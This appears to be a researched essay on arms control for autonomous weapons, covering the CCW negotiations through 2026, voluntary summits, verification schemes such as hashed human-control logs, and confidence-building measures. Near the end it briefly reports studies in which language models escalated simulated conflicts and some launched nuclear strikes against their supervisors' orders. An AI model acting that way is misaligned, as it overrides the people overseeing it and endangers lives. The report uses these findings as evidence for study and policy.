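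The ban covered real weapons. A Chinese state company was advertising a laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was developing one to mount on a rifle. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but on 1 September 1995 it announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The rifle project ended soon afterwards.

Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily incapacitate enemies by dazzling them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to this narrow scope. They also point out that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. The horror depended on how people imagined life without sight, so the doctors' evidence probably mattered more than it would have for a weapon whose effects everyone already knew. Laser engineers are not known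 to have helped bring about the ban by refusing to work on the weapons.

In both cases the United States changed its own policy before the treaty, more than two years before for germ weapons and about six weeks before for lasers. The campaign against autonomous weapons has tried to get a treaty without a prior change in US policy.

### How AI researchers opened the issue

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began warning about autonomous weapons in 2007. Two years later he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with a physicist and two philosophers. In 2013 the committee published a call for a ban signed by more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and other experts in 37 countries. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the same year, with help from Jody Williams, who had shared a Nobel Peace Prize for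 the campaign against land mines. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, urged governments to declare moratoria on the weapons.

In November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the first meeting Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thought that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed the second meeting, a few months before the 2015 open letter.

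Researchers deserve much of the credit for getting states to discuss these weapons so early, though human rights groups and public unease about armed drones also helped. The CCW created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Since then the talks have advanced mainly through small changes to the group's instructions, recorded in United Nations (2022, 2025).

| Year | What CCW members agreed to do |
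|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the weapons at an informal meeting |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument, still without deciding whether it will be binding |

In 2021 the ICRC and several campaign groups wanted negotiations on a treaty, but states agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC later called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

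Consensus slows the CCW's work because any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Even if each party had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 28%. In practice, a few governments raise most of the objections, so others that share them can stay quiet.

### What the major powers want

The United States prefers voluntary standards. In 2022 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing "principles and good practices", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to Jurist, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that any discussion must take account of states' defence needs.

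China appears more sympathetic to a ban, but only on weapons that meet a very narrow definition. The paper it submitted to the CCW in 2018 listed five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
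- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China used similar characteristics to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, an engineer could make it acceptable by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon that attacks regardless of its target and can't be recalled, so states could easily accept a ban using this definition, and it would restrain almost nobody. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons, but not their development.

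By December 2025 the expert group had provisionally agreed on a much broader description. Its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. China could accept this description without giving up its own, narrower idea of a ban, because the description covers what states are discussing, not what they will prohibit.

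In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. That resolution mainly asked Guterres for a report. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). This stronger text had almost as much support as the weaker one, and India no longer opposed it. But the United States, whose policy changes had preceded the earlier bans, now voted against.

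Scharre and Lamberth's conditions help to explain the resistance.

| Condition | Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for a state with nuclear weapons | Modest, since dazzling lasers did a similar job | High and rising |
| Perceived horror | High, with an ancient taboo against poison | High | Disputed, and lower for defensive systems |
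| Clear line | A whole class of weapons | Lasers designed to blind | None agreed |
| States that matter | A few with large programmes | A few with the technology | Many, because the technology is largely civilian |

Jamming has made autonomy more valuable. A drone steered by radio may be useless once the enemy blocks the signal, but one that finds its own target can carry on. Both sides in Ukraine have therefore had a strong reason to develop autonomous drones.

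The evidence of public horror at AI weapons is mixed. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, cited by Løvold, found that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control them. But it is easy to support a treaty in general terms, and when Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in China and the United States, respondents on average rated an autonomous defence system as more appropriate than not.

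AI as a whole is too broad to ban, so a treaty would have to name particular uses, such as small drones that hunt people. States might find it easier to agree to such a treaty before their armed forces come to depend on the weapons, but the ICRC says that armed forces are already using autonomous weapons and that these weapons are spreading fast.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had some momentum going into the CCW's review conference. On 4 September, the expert group had adopted by consensus a final report that included elements for a possible instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. More than 70 states signed joint statements that month saying they were ready to negotiate binding rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). At a forum in New York, Nigeria's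 defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said the rules would also have to assure states that restraint would not undermine their legitimate security interests.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals aimed at a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

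The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The final talks were private, so parts of the account rely on what delegates told outsiders.

A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main words in brackets, which marks them as disputed, and offered weaker alternatives. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand. During the night this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions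 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. Either the United States or Russia could block a binding result at that point. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as these two. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts states that were only open to negotiating among the supporters. China was not among the seven states that proposed negotiations.

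The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

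### Voluntary summits and the Rome Declaration

If the major powers objected only to binding law, they should have been willing to sign voluntary commitments. They have had three chances to do so, at summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action". The organisers did not invite Russia. Israel attended but did not sign. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China declined, though two months later Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk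 assessment and testing. The United States and China both declined.

In Spain, the United States turned down a non-binding text supported by close allies, including Britain, France and Germany. That refusal weakens the case it made in Geneva nine months later for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, although the Trump administration might accept a different voluntary text. China's refusals in 2024 and 2026 similarly raise doubts about how far it would go beyond its narrow definition.

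Scientists made another public appeal in July 2026, after an assembly of Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican. More than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026) in *AI for peace*. The assembly warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions on which humanity's survival depends. It urged world leaders to halt both arms races and called on the public to mobilise.

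Nobel laureates can draw attention to an appeal, as Albert Einstein did when he joined Bertrand Russell's in 1955. That appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, but nothing similar has followed from the Rome declaration so far. Neither the United States nor Russia softened its position at the CCW talks in Geneva that November, although four months is a short time to expect an effect, and those talks do not deal with nuclear weapons. The declaration belongs to the first two steps, objection and stigma, while the main obstacle for autonomous weapons is now the third, changing national policy in the states that are building them.

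### A slow norm or a cheap one

A hopeful reading of the record is that a norm is forming at the usual speed. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, and many of the meetings achieved little. Later bans often built on earlier ones, as the ban on cluster munitions did on the ban on land mines. States in the CCW have gone from discussing autonomous weapons to drafting an instrument on them, without the United States or Russia blocking any step.

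A norm can also affect states that reject the treaty behind it. In 1995 only 14 states at a CCW conference supported a ban on antipersonnel mines. Supporters then negotiated outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it promised not to use such mines outside the Korean Peninsula. By 2022, states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

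The land mine ban can also be read less hopefully, as evidence that norms bind mainly states with little to give up. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that many states joined the treaty when they felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out, and Russian forces have laid antipersonnel mines in several regions of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, began to withdraw from the treaty.

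The supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons fit this pattern fairly well. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists 14 sponsors of a draft binding protocol in 2023, including Costa Rica, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. None of the 14 was a leading developer of military AI. Pakistan has long supported a ban even though it has a strong army and a dangerous rival. But it might gain from a ban that restrained India, which has more money to spend on such weapons, so its support is not clear evidence of self-sacrifice.

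If a norm is forming, states with advanced programmes should begin to give things up for it, for example by cancelling a weapon or slowing one down by adding a human veto. No government is publicly known to have done this because of the CCW talks. The United States has become less willing to support even voluntary commitments, and the wording that survived in Geneva does not require any state to give anything up. So far, the less hopeful of the two readings fits the evidence better. It could still prove wrong, since blinding lasers looked hard to ban until the Pentagon changed its policy a few weeks before the protocol was adopted.

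A treaty outside the CCW would avoid the American and Russian vetoes, and Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people must now look elsewhere. It could define the weapon and increase the stigma against it, as the Mine Ban Treaty did for landmines. But Crootof doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Such a treaty would do little to reassure an engineer in Arvia if Belmar had not signed.

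AI researchers may be more useful in the next two years as technical experts than as petitioners. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call on AI researchers to help lead the research needed for agreements, because diplomats do not yet have adequate definitions of the dangers or ways to reduce them. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, doubt that states are ready for formal limits. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research.

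Some of the evidence already exists. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Results like these could do for military AI what the eye doctors' evidence did for lasers. PLA officers may also take them seriously, since Rong and Hu have already cited American research of this kind. But the experiments tested AI that advises or replaces commanders, whereas the CCW is discussing weapons that choose targets. For those weapons, negotiators need tests of how often a system mistakes a civilian for a soldier, and a definition that still covers a weapon if an engineer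 adds an off switch.

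## Checking that a rival has held back

Even if states agreed on which weapons to ban, each would want to know whether its rivals were keeping the agreement. Suppose Arvia and Belmar have both promised not to build autonomous weapons, and they are in the assurance game, where each should abstain only if the other is more likely than not to abstain. Arvia thinks there is a 40% chance that Belmar is keeping its promise. Inspectors visit Belmar and find nothing. If a cheating Belmar would pass the inspection 95% of the time, Arvia's estimate rises only to about 41%, and Arvia should still build. If the inspectors would catch cheating 60% of the time, the estimate rises to 62.5%, and Arvia should abstain. Belmar's restraint, even if sincere, therefore gives Arvia little reason to hold back unless Arvia can verify it.

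### A weapon that changes with its software

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, describes a similar problem with missiles. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet missile and space programmes shared rockets and launch facilities, which made them hard to tell apart. The Americans asked for inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe think this happened because the missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart, though some scholars credit better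 satellites.

Remotely piloted and autonomous drones may never diverge in this way. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warned that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a switch in its software. An inspector could in principle read the code, but armed forces would consider this far too intrusive, and they could load a different version as soon as the inspector left.

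Gubrud and Altmann thought that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials under its own control, and that such a large test programme would be harder to hide. That may be true of a swarm designed to attack warships, but it is less true of simple weapons. As Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose their own targets.

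Even a weapon's use in battle may not show whether a rival has held back. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

### The dead zone

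Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widespread it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might learn. If a technology is widespread and its uses are hard to tell apart, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more than a state could accept.

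The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. They learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, so inspections expose few other military secrets. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to check. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and companies relied on satellites for so many purposes that inspections could expose much more. The Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

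Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, and placed five in the dead zone. Only one of the five, biological weapons, had an agreement, and that treaty has no inspectors. This supports the argument but does not prove it, partly because they did the grading themselves. Their summary also lists no negotiations over motor vehicles, another of the five, so fear of inspection can hardly have been the obstacle there. Drones, which they put in the dead zone from 2006, are so useful that states might have refused even limits that were easy to check.

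AI was not among the 24, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone. The Kargu-2 drone shows why. It shares much of its technology with civilian drones, and an inspector in a drone factory could learn the weak points of other military models or the design of a valuable commercial battery. An inspector could tell it from a camera drone by its explosive charge, but couldn't see whether it needs a human command to attack. A ban on all small armed drones would therefore be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones, but about 40 countries already have armed drones of some kind and few would give them up.

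A decision-support system such as Maven is even harder to check. It has no warhead to find, it uses image recognition much like that in civilian products, and it runs on computers that could be used for other work. To check how commanders use it, inspectors would need to see the intelligence it analyses, which would reveal what American satellites and drones can detect. From the outside, a strike looks the same whether an officer studied the recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in ten seconds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure.

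### What inspectors could look at

A state could still offer several kinds of evidence about its military AI.

| Check | What it would reveal | Secrets it would expose | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies | What the armed forces officially allow | Almost none | Ignore the policy in secret |
| Tests and weapons reviews | How carefully the state checks a weapon before using it | Few if it publishes only its procedures, many if it publishes results | Test one version and field another |
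| Logs of human decisions | Whether a person ordered a particular attack | Past tactics, and what operators could see | Use weapons that keep no logs, or have an operator approve everything |
| Limits on numbers or places | How many armed drones a state has, or where it sends them | The size and location of its forces | Hide small drones or arm civilian ones |
| Inspection of hardware | Whether a weapon can receive commands or run demanding software | Designs and weak points | Change the software afterwards |

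The United States already publishes some of its procedures and encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons, though it does not share its own reviews. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests similar openness about how armed forces test AI. A rival might learn from this how to make its own weapons more reliable, which is a drawback only if its effective weapons are a greater threat than its faulty ones.

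Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose shared international standards for these tests. Each government would test its own weapons to avoid disclosing sensitive details, but its rivals would have to trust the results. A result also applies only to the version tested. The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a substantial change to a model, but it does not define "substantial".

The most detailed proposal is for checking human control after an attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updates the scheme from 2013, which works as follows:

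1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A program turns each record into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record.
3. Devices with a publicly known design, called "glass boxes", store the codes and times at the station and on the weapon. The station also sends its code to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
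4. International inspectors collect the codes regularly, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for some of the original records and compute their codes again. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since the attack.

Inspectors could choose attacks at random, or choose those in which a drone had reacted suspiciously fast or a swarm had split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. If a state had faked the human command in one attack out of every 100, inspectors who examined 200 records at random would have about an 87% chance of picking at least one fake, though they would still have to recognise it.

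A determined cheat would use unregistered drones without glass boxes. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that weapons which destroy themselves in an attack need a different procedure. The scheme also relies on a radio link, so an operator whose link failed just after a legitimate shot could look like a violator. A log can record that someone pressed a button, but not whether they thought about the decision first.

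Limits on numbers or places do not depend on what the software does. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that outsiders can see and that are hard to change, such as size, range or payload. Cold War treaties did this when they banned whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried. States could also keep autonomous weapons out of a demilitarised zone or away from the routes of airliners. Since nobody can tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one by looking, the rule would probably have to exclude both. But the places where an incident is most likely to start a war are often claimed by two countries, and either might fear that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim.

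A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked much the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no equivalent measurement exists for AI.

Wreckage provides some evidence without the owner's permission. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lost huge numbers of them. According to Kallenborn, a drone with no means of receiving commands was very probably autonomous, while one without a specialised AI chip very probably was not. A drone with both the chip and a means of receiving commands could have been autonomous or remotely controlled. Designers can defeat this analysis with encryption or a self-destruct mechanism, and the enemy who collects the wreckage has a motive to accuse its owner.

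### Building tools that no state has agreed to use

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should develop the missing methods. They want tools that let several states examine agreed parts of a military system, such as its code, training data or logs, without exposing the rest. They also propose tamper-resistant equipment to monitor how much computing power armed forces use for AI. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that computing power is more closely related to danger in military AI than in AI generally. Even if they are right, small drones would probably fall below a limit on computing power, because they need much less of it than large language models.

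In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (*Arms Control Today*, July/August 2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter call for restraint before a technology becomes part of armed forces and hard to remove. In April 2026 their institute brought more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories to Pacific Grove, California, the site of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The organisers later released seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their subject is AI in nuclear and biological risks, but the case for acting early applies to other weapons too.

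For autonomous weapons, some of that time has already passed. In 2024 Altmann thought a preventive ban was still possible, but might not be within a few years. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says armed forces already use such weapons against targets like radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that these constraints are loosening. States could still agree early on rules for weapons that target people in towns, but it is too late to do so for all autonomous weapons.

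Both arguments face the objection that no state has agreed to let rivals check its military AI in these ways. Fujimoto and Benz concede that persuading the leading military powers to open their systems looks impossible at present. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Fujimoto and Benz answer that this makes the risks more urgent, but that does not give a government a reason to trust its rival's inspectors. Shaw and colleagues report that several AI companies and states have endorsed further meetings, which is a much smaller step than accepting inspections. When governments reviewed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this year, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft, and the conference still ended without agreement.

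The American seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986 weakened the claim that nobody could verify a nuclear test ban, so a verification tool can matter before governments agree to use it. But the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, partly over verification. The National Academies then studied the technical questions at the government's request and published reports in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes complained about verification to hide their other reasons for opposing a limit.

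A verification tool cannot make a government willing to use it, but it can remove an obstacle for one that already is. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", but the same report recommended looking for ways to verify it. Researchers could work on that problem without waiting for a treaty. The case for early limits on the weapons themselves is weaker, because states are reluctant to give up a weapon before they know how useful it will be.

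### Openness without limits

Confidence-building measures require less of states and let each side keep its weapons. They include sharing information, giving notice of military activities and agreeing how forces should behave near each other. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their warships.

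CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. One possible rule is that they may fire only if fired at first. Other countries would not need to read a drone's code to see whether it followed the rule. Vaynman and Volpe also think that states will have more success managing how AI weapons behave than limiting who has them. However, a rival may discover a violation only after the weapon has killed someone.

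Such agreements have a mixed record. Those between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, though both sides mostly avoided using firearms. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Some in China have shown interest in similar agreements for AI. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

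Governments are more likely to accept these measures than inspections because the measures require them to give up less, but this also means the measures restrain them less. Belmar could publish its test procedures, answer the hotline and obey every rule at sea while building as many autonomous weapons as it liked. The measures might still prevent an accidental war, and careful testing might delay a weapon or keep a human in control of it. Sealed logs could also start as a voluntary measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes until a state wanted to prove that one of its attacks had been under human control.

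Researchers may contribute more to this work than by abstaining. Refusal seldom stops a project unless nearly everyone qualified refuses, because someone else can take the job, but a small team could design a secure log without such wide participation. Altmann says researchers can develop and test the glass boxes in simulations first, though they will later need governments to supply hardware and take part in trials. Britain and Norway have run trials of this kind to test ways of checking that nuclear warheads have been dismantled.

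This work may also be open to people who cannot safely refuse. A Chinese engineer could study how to test a targeting system, since Chinese defence journals already discuss such problems, and could compare methods with an American if both governments allowed it. But better tests could make both countries' weapons more effective, so someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill may not want to work on the tests. They could work on the logs instead and still refuse to build the weapon.
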